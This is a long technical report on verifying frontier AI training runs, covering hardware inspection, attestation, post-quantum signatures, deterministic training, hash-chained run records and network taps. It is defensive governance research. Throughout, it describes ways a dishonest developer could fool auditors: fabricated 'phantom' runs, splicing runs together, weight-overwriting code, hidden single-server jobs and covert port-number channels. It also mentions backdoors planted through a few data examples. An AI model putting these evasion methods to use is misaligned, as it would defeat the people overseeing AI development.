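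For this reason he thinks demanding tamper-proof chips is a mistake. He prefers the approach of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors look for evidence of tampering. This approach fits the assumption of a covert adversary well, since a prover that wants to appear compliant has to worry about traces that an inspector may find years later.

Inspection is the simplest way to detect altered chips. If inspectors examine 300 of 16,384 chips at random and the prover has altered 1% of them, the chance of picking at least one altered chip is about 95%. If the prover has altered only 16 chips, the chance falls to 26%. Inspectors must also recognise an altered chip, which may require taking it apart. Brundage and colleagues include such destructive tests in their highest level of assurance for AI audits, and do not consider that level feasible yet.

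Seals and enclosures can help secure the hardware between visits. An enclosure can prevent someone from reaching the chip, or at least record the attempt. *AViD Workshop 2026* mentions work on detecting tampering from the physical properties of the hardware. Locked cages and cameras help against a dishonest employee, but they are little use against a dishonest owner unless the guards, or the people who watch the recordings, also answer to the verifier.

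Rival states may need methods that do not depend on a chip both sides trust. Sensors outside the machines can measure power consumption, which roughly indicates what the machines are doing. Falsifying a chip's reports does not change these measurements. At the workshop, Mauricio Baker of the research organisation RAND outlined another option, based on memory challenges. In a simple version, the verifier fills a chip's spare memory with random data and later demands a very quick answer calculated from that data. A prover that has overwritten the data to make room for a hidden model cannot answer in time. For this to work, the verifier has to know the memory's size and speed accurately.

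### Chips designed for verification

In 2025 Petrie, Aarne and colleagues proposed the *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee*, or FlexHEG, which would build verification into AI hardware. The design adds a second chip, the *guarantee processor*, and seals both chips in a protective enclosure. All instructions and data going to or from the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor, so it can keep a signed record of how much computation took place and the hashes of the training data. If sensors detect an intrusion, the device erases its secret keys and can permanently disable itself.

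The guarantee processor could use an open design such as OpenTitan or Caliptra, which anyone can examine. This would reduce the need to trust the manufacturer, though Gloria Z points out that factories and supply chains remain hard to inspect. A verifier who has read the design still has to confirm that the factory followed it.

The designers are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early ones to compromise on security and think strong physical protection could take several years. Ansari adds that nobody has published how much an AI chip slows down when all its data passes through a second processor. He also cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take four more years before enough chips have them. If work began in January 2027, such chips would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

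His ratings of the main options are as follows. "Needs research" means that the idea is plausible but has no working prototype.

| Mechanism | Rating | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Usable now | Needs many people and is not continuous |
| Chip registry | Near term | Easier while few factories make advanced chips |
| Attestation with existing commercial features | Near term | Not built to resist the owner |
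| Attestation that resists a state | Needs research | Physical attacks |
| TEE evidence about a whole training job | Needs research | Limited support for many chips |
| FlexHEG | Needs research | Physical security and development time |

Ansari based these ratings on published work and did not test any hardware. When his sources disagreed, he took the more cautious view, so some ratings may lag behind the newest products. The ranking is still believable because the options near the top need few changes to the chips.

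### Signatures that have to last

Attestation reports carry public-key signatures, which are secure only as long as nobody can work out the chip's secret key from its public key. A large enough quantum computer could do this for the two most common families of signature, RSA and elliptic curves. Nobody has built one, but cryptographers have developed *post-quantum* algorithms that should resist such an attack.

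On 2 December 2026, three US agencies (the NSA, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the cybersecurity agency CISA) announced in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography in current use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but they urged industry to upgrade quickly. Eight companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, expressed support the same day in OpenAI's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*.

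The agencies did not reveal which algorithms the discoveries affect. Xataka's *Casi todo Internet ya cifra para la era cuántica* reports that the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda suspects 256-bit elliptic curves are much weaker than people believed, even against ordinary computers. He infers this from the algorithms the NSA wants organisations to look for in their systems. Nobody has confirmed it, and the NSA's guidance does not describe any of those algorithms as broken (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

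The most important advice for attestation is in separate NSA guidance to operators of national security systems. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that the guidance gives priority to firmware signatures and *hardware roots of trust*, the fixed keys and code on which attestation rests, because these may be difficult or impossible to update later. For example, one of Petrie's earlier designs builds elliptic-curve circuits and public keys permanently into the chip, so its owner could change the algorithm only by replacing the hardware.

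New purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). Important federal systems have until the end of 2031 to switch to quantum-resistant signatures, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic’s findings leave digital identity’s post-quantum transition on track*. Neither deadline applies to private AI data centres as such, so chips with older signatures will probably remain in use there for years.

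The joint statements do not discuss existing signatures, but they clearly imply that these signatures could become unreliable as evidence. Suppose a chip signs a report in 2026, and by 2034 somebody can calculate the chip's secret key. That person could then forge a report with a 2026 date and different firmware, and both reports would pass the signature check. A guilty prover could also dismiss the genuine report as a forgery.

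Most organisations have worried about encryption first, because an adversary can store encrypted messages now and read them once quantum computers can break the encryption. In *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, the cryptographer Edoardo Persichetti, interviewed by Paoletto, is less concerned about brief authentication, such as logging in to a bank. An attestation that the verifier checks immediately is similar to a login, but one that it keeps as evidence for a later audit has to stay convincing for as long as anyone might dispute the run.

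The verifier can protect old reports without replacing any chips. It can add each report and its certificates to a Merkle tree on arrival and publish the root with a date. A report that someone forges in 2034 will not be in the tree from 2026. This works because hash functions such as SHA-256 do not depend on the mathematics behind RSA or elliptic curves, and the known quantum attacks weaken them much less. The verifier must do this while the original signatures are still trustworthy, since a date added later cannot rule out an earlier forgery.

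The verifier can also add its own post-quantum signature to each report. The obvious choice is ML-DSA, a US standard, but on 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind it. According to Anthropic's announcement, which appears in ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026), the attack poses no practical threat at real key sizes but lowered the company's long-term confidence in this type of mathematics. Outside cryptographers who reviewed the work recommend combining algorithms with different foundations. A verifier could therefore sign each report with both ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, a standard that uses hash functions and is not affected by this attack, so a forger would have to break both.

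## Making the run repeatable enough to check

A verifier who loads a checkpoint and repeats the next training step may get slightly different weights from the prover's, even with a complete specification and healthy chips. Chips round nearly every number they calculate. The rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers, and that order can change from one repetition to the next.

### A sum that depends on its order

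Suppose a calculator keeps only three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4:

```
(100 + 0.4) + 0.4  =  100 + 0.4  =  100
100 + (0.4 + 0.4)  =  100 + 0.8  =  101
```

In the top line, 100.4 rounds to 100 both times, so the two small numbers disappear. In the bottom line, they combine into 0.8, which is enough to round the total up. The exact answer is 100.8.

Chips do the same in binary. FP32 keeps about seven decimal digits, so in an example from *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), (10^8 + 10^-6) − 10^8 comes out as zero, while 10^8 − 10^8 + 10^-6 gives the correct 10^-6. The effect is usually much smaller. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024), adding 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 in two different orders gives FP32 results that differ only in the last two binary digits. Rounding both results to 16 bits removes the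 difference, but with 10.02, 13.1628 and 0.2, the results still differ after rounding.

### How rounding errors reach the weights

Training consists largely of computing long sums. In Llama 3.1 405B, one entry in a matrix product can be the sum of 16,384 smaller products, and a chip divides this work among many small processors.

On a single chip, the main source of variation is *attention*, the part of a language model that computes how strongly each token should draw on the others. When the chip calculates attention's gradients (the *backward pass*), many processors add their contributions to the same total in memory. In the fast default mode, each processor adds its contribution as soon as it finishes, so the order depends on timing. Qiang and colleagues ran the same backward pass ten times and found an average maximum deviation of up to 4.9×10^-4, which fell to zero when the order was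 fixed.

The chips then add up their gradients across the cluster. The communication library sets the order of addition based on the message size, the number of chips and the network layout, so a run that loses a server and continues with fewer copies of the model may round differently from then on. Some software also times several versions of a matrix multiplication and picks the fastest, which may be different next time.

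A verifier that uses a different model of chip has further problems. Chips with different numbers of processors split sums differently. Some calculate a × b + c with one rounding and others with two. Apple's graphics chips treat extremely small numbers as zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default. The random number generators also differ, so the same seed can produce different random choices.

All these differences start in the last digits and grow during training, because a slightly different gradient gives slightly different weights, which then change the next gradient. Srivastava and colleagues trained an image classifier, ResNet-50, on three types of NVIDIA chip with the same software, seed and deterministic settings. The weights moved further apart as training went on, and the finished models had accuracies between 89.9% and 90.7%. Repeated runs on the same type of chip gave identical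 results.

The problem is getting worse as developers adopt 4-bit number formats to save memory and time. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared a language model's predictions on two chips and on four. Changing the number of chips altered 18 times as many predicted tokens in the 4-bit format MXFP4 as in BF16. They also trained the model for 200 steps on AMD chips and on NVIDIA chips, using ordinary MXFP4 software. The training error typically differed by about 1% between the two, and by 20% at one step.

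### Forcing every bit to match

*Bitwise determinism* means that the same inputs give exactly the same bits every time. The verifier can then compare hashes, and the prover can no longer blame a mismatch on rounding. But this often holds only on one kind of machine. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), the deterministic mode of PyTorch, which Meta used, guarantees identical results only within one release on one platform. The verifier therefore needs the same chips and software as the prover, and usually the same arrangement of chips.

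Peigné and colleagues measured the overhead of repeatability by training a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100s with the order of additions fixed in attention, matrix multiplication and communication between chips.

| Length of each text, in tokens | Normal time per step | Deterministic time per step | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 531.8 ms | 540.3 ms | 1.6% |
| 4,096 | 999.1 ms | 1,038.0 ms | 3.9% |
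| 8,192 | 1,129.9 ms | 1,222.0 ms | 8.2% |

Most of the slowdown came from the backward pass of attention, which took 23 to 82% longer, with the largest increases for long texts. Matrix multiplication added only about 0.8 percentage points and communication almost nothing. Meta trained mainly on sequences of 8,192 tokens, so the last row is the closest match. But attention takes up a smaller share of the arithmetic in a model with wider layers, so the percentage slowdown for a 405-billion-weight model could be lower.

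The test did not include *tensor parallelism*, in which several chips share the arithmetic of each layer and have to combine their results at every layer. Meta's chips did this in groups of eight. For messages above 128 megabytes, Peigné and colleagues found only two deterministic settings, which reduced communication bandwidth by 64% and 89%. They say in one passage that the faster setting could add 6 to 10% to the time per step, and in another that the effect on a whole run is probably small because chips can communicate and calculate at the same time. They have not tested either claim. They propose writing a special communication routine that would avoid the loss.

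Much of the slowdown from making attention deterministic comes from waiting. In the deterministic mode of FlashAttention-3, a widely used attention program, processors add their contributions in a fixed order, so one that finishes early must wait. Qiang and colleagues found that this reduced throughput by up to 37.9%, making the calculation take up to about 61% longer. In one of their improved schedules, each processor starts on a different block of the text. The processors are then adding to different totals at any moment, so they can keep a fixed order without waiting for one another.

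The new schedules made the backward pass up to 1.28 times as fast as it was in the old deterministic mode, and sped up whole model layers by about 5% on average. Even if the largest gain applied to the worst case, the backward pass would reach only about 80% of its normal speed. At the longest text length in one set of tests, the new schedule was slightly slower than the old one because the processors spent too much time coordinating.

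Some developers may accept this drawback without pressure from a verifier, because an error is much easier to track down if engineers can reproduce it. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes deterministic software for pre-training, post-training and running the finished model, with "minimal performance overhead". This is the company's own assessment, but it suggests that determinism is practical for a leading model.

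### Matching bits on different chips

Rival states that refuse to rely on each other's hardware need identical results, bit for bit, from different chips, so determinism on one kind of chip does not help them. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) got different chips to produce the same bits for a complete pre-training run. They trained a model with 1.6 billion weights on 48 H100s over 29.5 days.

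On every type of chip, their software adds numbers in the same order, rounds multiplication and addition separately, and treats extremely small numbers as zero. It calculates each random number from the seed and a position, so every chip would get the same number. The order of the training data does not depend on the number of chips. An auditor can therefore repeat a step on a single machine, which works through the 48 chips' shares one after another and adds up the gradients in the original order.

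This made training 5.2 to 6.8 times slower than with ordinary PyTorch. The lower figure comes from the full cluster, where a slow network also held back the ordinary version, and it excludes the time needed to record a hash of the training state at every step, as Donaghy and colleagues did. With the hash, the full cluster was about 6.7 times slower. The prover has to accept this slowdown for the whole run, because a step trained in the ordinary way would not match the auditor's repetition. The slowdown may be worthwhile for a small open model, but few developers would accept it for a frontier run.

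Rhyner and colleagues found a cheaper method for MXFP4. The order of additions affects the result only if something gets rounded along the way. A calculator with four digits would get 100.8 in the earlier example whichever numbers it added first. MXFP4 numbers have so few digits that chips can often add up their products in FP32 without any rounding. If a and b are the two rows of numbers, written as whole-number multiples of a small enough unit, the main condition is:

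```
|a1 × b1| + |a2 × b2| + ... + |aK × bK|  <  2^24
```

FP32 can hold every whole number up to 2^24, so if the products being added are whole numbers whose absolute values total no more than 2^24, no partial sum needs rounding, whatever the order. Checking this condition directly would take as long as the original sum, so the software calculates an upper limit on the total by multiplying the sum of the absolute values in one row by the largest absolute value in the other. If that limit is above 2^24, the software tries more precise limits, and if those are also too high, it recalculates the result exactly. In a test on educational web text, 99.2% of the matrix results met the condition.

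With this method, training an 8-billion-weight model for 200 steps gave identical results on AMD and NVIDIA chips. On AMD chips, the results also stayed the same when Rhyner and colleagues changed the number of chips and how the work was divided among them. With large inputs, training took 11.8 to 60.5% longer than ordinary MXFP4 training but was still at least as fast as ordinary BF16 training. With small inputs, it took up to 77.3% longer than ordinary MXFP4 training.

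The tests used at most four chips, so they provide little evidence about how the method would perform on a cluster of thousands. The method also depends on numbers with few digits and would not work as it stands for a BF16 run like Meta's. But if developers move to 4-bit training anyway, the method may be the best option for a verifier whose hardware differs from the developer's.

### Recording the rounding decisions

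Srivastava and colleagues allow small differences between the two chips' results and then correct them. The prover calculates each layer in 64-bit precision and rounds the result to 32 bits. Most differences are small enough for rounding to remove, except when a value lies almost exactly halfway between two 32-bit values.

Suppose the permitted values are whole numbers. The prover's chip gets 2.4999, which rounds to 2, and the verifier's gets 2.5001, which rounds to 3. If the prover has recorded "down", the verifier can correct its result to 2. A recorded direction can also introduce an error. If the prover gets 2.0001 and the verifier 1.9999, both round to 2, but a recorded "down" would change the verifier's result to 1. The prover therefore records a direction only when its result is well away from the nearest permitted value, in practice by more than a quarter of the gap between adjacent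 values. Otherwise it records "ignore".

The method produced identical weights for every pairing of three older NVIDIA chips: the A40, the Titan XP and the RTX 2080 Ti. The tests covered full training of ResNet-50, which has 23 million weights, and further training of the language model GPT-2, which has 117 million. Rounding without the log did not stop the models from diverging. Training took the prover 1.2 to 1.4 times as long and the verifier 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. Srivastava and colleagues attribute part of this slowdown to their unoptimised prototype.

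Storage is a bigger obstacle. Each note has three possible values, so five of them fit into one byte (3^5 = 243, and a byte can hold 256 values). Even after compression, the log for GPT-2 took up 20 megabytes for a step of 512 tokens, or about 39 kilobytes per token. At that rate, a log for the 15.6 trillion tokens of Meta's run would fill some 600 petabytes, and a model with more and wider layers would need more per token. Nearly all of the log goes unused, since the verifier needed only 20 to 25 corrections per step. The method would be far more practical if someone could predict which corrections the verifier will need, but nobody has a way to do that yet.

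The log also gives a dishonest prover some influence over the result. If the prover knows which chip the verifier will use, it can find the values where the verifier will follow the log and choose the direction that suits it. Srivastava and colleagues argue that the prover could not use this to plant a backdoor of its choice, because the data and settings still have to be correct. They also found that differences between chips changed the model much less than reordering the training data did. This is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that the prover's influence is harmless. Training GPT-2 took about 20 corrections in each of roughly 2,100 steps, which gives the prover an enormous number of combinations, although each choice changes one intermediate value only slightly. Srivastava and colleagues leave the question of what a prover could achieve with these combinations to future work.

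No one has yet adapted the method to training spread over many chips. Frontier developers use 16-bit or smaller number formats, so the measured slowdowns may not apply to their training runs.

### Accepting results within a tolerance

A verifier can also allow for small differences by repeating a step and accepting the prover's result if it is within a fixed limit of the verifier's own. The prover can then train at full speed with ordinary software, but the check's reliability depends on how well the limit is chosen.

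*TAO* (2025), a scheme for checking neural-network calculations, combines two kinds of limit on how far results may differ. The first is derived from the rounding rules of the IEEE-754 standard for floating-point arithmetic. A chip that follows the standard and runs the calculation as claimed cannot exceed this limit, but over many layers it becomes too wide to be useful, so *TAO* applies it only to single operations. The second is set at a high percentile of the differences recorded when the same calculation is run on different devices. In normal operation, *TAO* added about 0.3% delay for the language model Qwen3-8B.

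To calibrate a limit for training, the verifier can take several checkpoints and repeat the steps that follow them on every permitted type of chip and arrangement. The checkpoints must come from different stages of the run because the size of the gradient changes. In the OPEN-1B run, the gradient's overall size was typically about 0.13 but reached 7.06 early on. Different operations also need different limits. Srivastava and colleagues found larger differences between chips in convolutions, which involve many additions, than in normalisation layers.

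The verifier should do these repetitions itself or watch them closely, since a prover could submit unusually noisy results to get a wide limit. Each comparison should also cover only a few steps from a shared checkpoint, because over hundreds of steps honest runs can drift further apart than any reasonable limit would allow.

If the limit is too narrow, the verifier will accuse honest provers. For example, if 99.9% of honest repetitions pass and the verifier makes 1,000 independent comparisons, an honest prover has a 63% chance of failing at least one. Reducing this chance to 1% requires a limit that only about one honest repetition in 100,000 would fail. Confirming such a low rate directly would take around 300,000 repetitions without a failure, so the verifier would have to estimate how rare the largest differences are, or repeat any failed comparison before drawing conclusions.

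If the limit is too wide, the prover can alter the training and stay within it. Ordinary rounding errors vary in direction and partly cancel out, so over 10,000 steps they add up to roughly 100 times a single error. Deliberate changes of the same size, all in one direction, add up to 10,000 times. The verifier should therefore check both the size of the differences and whether they keep pointing the same way. Even this may not stop a careful attacker. Srivastava and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers forged evidence for an earlier scheme that compared weights within a tolerance.

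Small changes to the data are especially hard to catch. Donaghy and colleagues point out that a few examples can be enough to plant a backdoor. In Meta's largest batches, one sequence of 8,192 tokens was about one two-thousandth of the batch, so replacing it might change the average gradient very little. Matching within a tolerance seems good enough to catch a prover that skipped much of the training or used a different model, but exact matching is much safer for checking a claim that no one tampered with the data.

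### Why reinforcement learning is harder to repeat

In reinforcement learning, the model generates much of its training material during the run, whereas pre-training uses text that exists before the run begins. The model answers a prompt, then a program or another model scores the answer, and the next training step makes high-scoring answers more likely. To repeat the run from the beginning, the verifier has to reproduce the answers too.

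A small rounding difference can change an answer completely, because each token the model writes depends on those before it. Rhyner and colleagues had a model answer 32 questions, always choosing the most probable next token so that chance played no part. They used deterministic BF16 software, which gave the same answers whenever they repeated the same setup. But when they processed the questions in groups of four instead of one at a time, three answers changed. When they also spread the work over four chips, seven changed. With their own exact method, none changed. In a real run, the size of each group often depends on how many requests are waiting.

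*Batch-invariant* software gives the same answer however many inputs are processed together. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that an early version had an overhead of about 61.5%, which the team behind SGLang, a program for running language models, reduced to about 34%. The team also used the software to make complete reinforcement-learning runs reproducible, so the problem can be solved at least under controlled conditions.

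Developers often use one program to generate answers and another to train on them, and the two can assign different probabilities to the same text. This mismatch can harm training, so developers have a reason to fix it apart from verification. The method in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) makes both programs add numbers in the same tree-shaped order, so their results match bit for bit. Rhyner and colleagues list its overhead as 22 to 63%.

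Timing also causes problems that better arithmetic cannot fix. To keep all the chips busy, developers may generate answers *asynchronously*, while training continues on other chips. A long answer may begin under one version of the weights and end under a newer one. The answers that finish first go into the next batch, so a brief network delay can change what the model learns from. A verifier can reproduce such a run only if the prover has logged which weights produced each part of an answer and which answers went into each batch.

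Outside tools make a run even harder to repeat. A model may search the web, run a program or query a database while it works on an answer. A month later, a web page may have changed, or a program that barely met its time limit may exceed it. The prover can save each tool's response and reuse it in the repetition, but the verifier then has to trust that the saved response is genuine.

Peigné and colleagues have not yet extended their scheme to reinforcement learning. They suggest committing to the random seeds and the scoring rule, and checking that the original weights and seeds produce the recorded answers. If another model does the scoring, that model's training needs a commitment too. They would start with mathematics and programming tasks, where a fixed rule or a test can score the answer.

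With complete records, the verifier could treat the saved answers as ordinary training data and repeat the weight updates much as it would for pre-training. It could regenerate a sample of the answers separately. But it cannot regenerate a web page that no longer exists, so for material from outside tools it needs a record that the prover could not have invented afterwards.

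## Recording the run while it happens

Each training step overwrites the weights and optimiser state from the previous step, so nobody can later establish what went into a given step unless the prover recorded it at the time. The *run record* describes what actually happened in the run, as opposed to what should happen under the specification.

### What goes into the record

| When | What the prover records |
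|---|---|
| Every step | Step number and time; positions of the batch's examples in the committed data set; state of the random number generators; learning rate; *loss* (the model's average prediction error); hashes of the weights and optimiser state before and after the step |
| Every checkpoint | Weights and optimiser state; position in the data; state of the random number generators; software versions and arrangement of the chips; a hash of the whole |
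| Every interruption | Cause; last completed step; checkpoint reloaded; abandoned steps; chips replaced; new attestation reports |

Most of these entries let a verifier repeat a step. The hashes before and after each step also link the steps. The hash after step 700,000 must match the hash before step 700,001, so a prover that swaps in other weights between the two steps creates a mismatch. *Training Witnesses*, a system that signs a record of every step, makes this comparison for each pair of neighbouring records.

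The logged loss is weak evidence, since the prover can log any number. But logging it adds almost no overhead, and a sudden jump with no matching event shows the verifier where to start looking.

The prover should record faults as soon as they occur. Peigné and colleagues estimate that a run of this size has between about 100 and 1,000 silent data corruptions, far more than the six interruptions that Meta attributed to such corruption in 54 days. The prover cannot log an error it never noticed, but if a step later fails to match, a log of failed self-tests and replaced chips makes it more believable that a fault was the cause.

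Hashing all the weights at every step would be slow, so *Training Witnesses* multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed, much narrower random matrix and hashes the smaller result. To change the weights without changing this result, a prover has to alter many of them at once, which makes the change easier to catch by repeating steps. For a model with 2 billion weights on two chips, the whole system, including repeating 1% of the steps, increased training time by up to 19% and memory use by up to 11%. This was the largest model tested, and Llama 3.1 405B is about 200 times as large.

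The system also hashes every short sequence of tokens in a batch, so a verifier can check whether a passage, such as a benchmark question, was in the training data. This is useful for open research, but a developer with secret data may object because the verifier could use the same hashes to test guesses about what the data contain.

Peigné and colleagues would record intermediate results as well as weights. At every step, the chips would compute Merkle roots of six sets of numbers in each layer, including the layer's input and output. For Meta's 126 layers, that makes 756 roots. At 32 bytes each, they take up 24 kilobytes per step and about 28 gigabytes over 1.15 million steps, or 3.6 terabytes if each of the 128 copies of the model needs its own roots. A data centre can easily store either amount. Computing the roots is a greater burden than storing them. One version slows training by 1.6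 to 3.3%, and Peigné and colleagues expect an optimised one to slow it by 0.5 to 1.5%.

### Hash chains and outside timestamps

A *hash chain* makes each entry in the record depend on all the earlier ones, much like the protected register in attestation:

```
entry(t) = H( entry(t−1) ‖ record(t) )
```

Changing the record of step 500,000 therefore changes every later entry, but a prover that holds the only copy can quickly recalculate those entries. So someone else has to hold a recent entry. The prover can send the latest one to the verifier every hour, and the verifier signs it together with the time. The prover can also post it to a public ledger. *OVIG* puts only Merkle roots on a blockchain, while the checkpoints, optimiser states and data stay off it. In Shavit's scheme, too, the verifier holds only hashes until a check begins.

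If a run like Meta's takes 70 days, each step takes about five seconds. With hourly timestamps, the prover can rewrite at most the last 700 or so steps. The prover should not know during that hour which steps the verifier will check. In Peigné and colleagues' scheme, the auditor signs the end of a stretch of the chain before revealing the random number that selects the steps.

Signing each entry gives some protection against stolen keys. In *Training Witnesses*, each key signs one entry, and the system derives the next key from a hash of the old one. Somebody who steals a key cannot work out the earlier ones, and so cannot forge earlier entries.

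A timestamp shows that an entry existed by a certain time, but the prover could have written it much earlier. As in attestation, the verifier can rule that out with a fresh random number, which the prover must include in the chain. *Training Witnesses* puts the number in the first entry and allows one attempt per number. If the prover abandons the run, the attempt counts as a failure. Otherwise, a prover could keep restarting until the random checks missed its false steps.

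### A consistent record of a run that never took place

Suppose a developer trained a model last year and kept all its records. This year it feeds those records into a new hash chain, one step every five seconds, while its chips train something else. The timestamps are genuine, and the new chain contains the verifier's random number. Any step the verifier repeats will match the records because the training did happen, but it happened last year on different chips.

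Peigné and colleagues call such invented work "phantom computations" and warn that a prover can fabricate consistent commitments for them if all the records come from the prover. The trick with the old run fails if the verifier's random number affects the training itself, for example by setting the starting weights and the order of the data. Last year's run would then have the wrong starting weights. Baker and colleagues list both measures among the conditions a believable record should meet. They note that much reinforcement learning cannot meet the condition on data order, because its data do not exist before training.

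Without a complete old run, a prover can still "glue" parts of different runs together and present them as one. The only false step is at the join, so a verifier who checks a random sample of steps will probably miss it. A prover can also submit dishonest code. Baker and colleagues describe "training" code that overwrites the weights with values calculated beforehand and hidden in the data. Repeating such a step gives a perfect match, so someone has to check that the code really trains the model.

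Even a random number that affects the training cannot show where the training took place. A prover with an undeclared data centre could run the declared job there and use the declared chips for something secret.

One response is to put a trusted recorder on the prover's machines. *Training Witnesses* ships a deliberately scrambled program that checks the surrounding software and signs the entries. This assumes that the prover cannot imitate the program, extract its code or modify it unnoticed. That assumption seems acceptable for a public leaderboard of research models, which is what its developers built. It is much less convincing against a company or state that controls the machine and can spend months taking the program apart. A record is stronger if some of it comes from equipment the prover does not control.

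### A prototype in which someone else keeps the record

The simplest independent witness is a third party that carries out the training. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype of such a service. The service produces an "AI bill of materials", a signed list of what went into a model, based on the ingredient lists that some software companies already publish.

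An engineer submits a model, a data set and training parameters through a restricted interface, the system's only entry point. A scheduler passes the job to a worker, which trains the model in an isolated container (a closed-off environment with a fixed set of software). The worker then hashes the inputs, the finished model, the logs and the measurements. It links them in a record that uses in-toto, an existing format for signed evidence about software production, and signs the bill of materials with the platform's key. The files go into storage that only the platform can write to, and anyone with the public key can later confirm that they have not changed. A separate scanner checks the workers' software for known security flaws.

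The platform works, but only for small jobs. It can train models for classification and regression (predicting a category or a number) on tables and images, using the TensorFlow library. Vandendriessche and colleagues tested it on one computer with an RTX 3060, a consumer graphics card. Creating a record took between 0.35 and 0.39 seconds on average, whether training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. This added about 3% to the running time of the shortest jobs and under 0.2% to that of the longest.

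These percentages are a poor guide to a frontier run. The platform hashes files before and after training, but does not record each step. Hashing 810 gigabytes of weights at one gigabyte per second would take about 13 minutes, although many processors could share the work. Engineers also cannot run their own code on the platform, because they could use it to falsify the record. This is a bigger obstacle, since frontier developers write much of their own training software and change it constantly. They would also have to give their models and data to whoever runs the platform. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back such a service, which might suit a hospital or a bank better than a leading AI company. They describe the system as a proof of concept that is not ready for production, and it does not detect data poisoned before submission.

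### Witnesses on the network

If the prover keeps control of the machines, a verifier can monitor the data sent over the cables between them. During training, the chips constantly exchange gradients and weights, and this traffic must match the declared run if that run took place. A developer who replays last year's records while training another model would send the wrong gradients over the network.

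A *network tap* copies the traffic on a cable. On an optical fibre, a passive splitter diverts part of the light into a second fibre without changing the message. Baker and colleagues estimate that each tap would receive around 100 gigabytes of traffic between servers per second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. The tap cannot store all of this, so it has to keep a random sample or process the data as they arrive.

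Peigné and colleagues choose to hash the network traffic. The auditor installs a device that captures the packets, strips out the parts that vary for technical reasons, and adds hashes of the contents to a Merkle tree. When the auditor later challenges a step, the prover repeats it, works out what the chips must have sent, and shows that this gives the same tree. Commercial taps exist, but they want an open design that outsiders can examine and that hashes at least 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second. They list building one as an open problem.

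The alternative is an *attested network card*. Every server already has network cards, and some newer cards contain processors that can run extra programs. The card hashes the traffic, and attestation shows which firmware the card is running. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that a modern card such as NVIDIA's ConnectX-8 handles up to 800 gigabits per second and can encrypt data as it passes through. A network card is usually simpler than a server's main processor, so it has fewer weaknesses for an attacker to exploit. A data centre can also replace the card with one from another manufacturer, as Amazon is doing in some of its NVIDIA systems.

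If the card does the encrypting itself, it could record data before encryption, whereas a tap on the cable would record only the encrypted version. Confidential computing often encrypts traffic between chips, so the evidence it provides and the evidence from recorded traffic can interfere with each other. Baker and colleagues suggest giving the encryption keys only to checking equipment that the prover supervises, or leaving confidential computing off in normal operation.

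A tap requires less trust than a card, because the verifier can own it and it doesn't depend on the prover's firmware. Peigné and colleagues consider the card weaker against an adversary that can tamper with firmware or the supply chain, but easier to introduce in existing data centres. They would accept cards from early adopters and eventually require taps everywhere.

Both methods depend on knowing exactly which bytes an honest run would send. NCCL, NVIDIA's communication library, does not guarantee a stable format, and its byte order changes with its settings. Chips also often pass partial sums around a ring, so the cable may never carry a finished gradient. Peigné and colleagues suggest a modified NCCL with a fixed format, a small program that copies each message into a standard form before it leaves, or a "verifiable" mode from the vendor. Until one of these exists, a verifier can collect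 hashes but cannot reliably match them to a repeated step. Baker and colleagues consider the more ambitious goal of using the traffic to prove that a cluster ran *only* the declared program, and call it an unsolved problem.

### Traffic that stays inside a server

Taps and network cards miss traffic that never leaves the server. The eight chips in one of Meta's servers exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between chips, which bypasses the network cards. The partial results they combine at every layer therefore stay inside the server. The outside network carries other traffic, such as the gradients that copies of the model share.

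A tap on NVLink itself would have to handle terabytes per second. NVLink is also proprietary, and the connection between a chip and its memory is sealed inside the package that holds them both. Baker and colleagues therefore expect taps on these connections to be very difficult to build. Peigné and colleagues consider having the chips hash the traffic in a trusted execution environment, but NVIDIA's current confidential computing lacks both the access and the speed this would require.

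Because of this gap, a job that fits inside one server could stay hidden. Eight H100s together have 640 gigabytes of memory, enough to run or adapt a fairly large model without sending anything to another machine. The problem grows as manufacturers connect more chips directly. NVIDIA's NVL72 systems join 72 chips over NVLink, so a much larger job could run without sending data through a network card.

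### The secure gateway

A hidden job has limited use if its results cannot leave the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway that hashes everything entering or leaving the data centre. The gateway must also block hidden messages. For example, a sender can transmit one bit by choosing between ports 5000 and 5001 for a connection (ports are numbers that direct traffic to the right program). At 1,000 connections per second, this adds up to about 10 megabytes a day.

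An outgoing packet passes through the gateway as follows:

1. Before the packet arrives, a device belonging to the prover and one belonging to the verifier prepare random numbers. Each commits to a number, both reveal them, and the gateway combines the two, so neither side can choose the result.
2. The packet reaches the gateway unencrypted, because the gateway sits between the internal network and the equipment that encrypts outgoing traffic.
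3. The gateway overwrites the parts of the packet's header that a sender could choose freely, such as certain port numbers, with the prepared random numbers. It keeps a table of the changes so that replies still reach the right machine.
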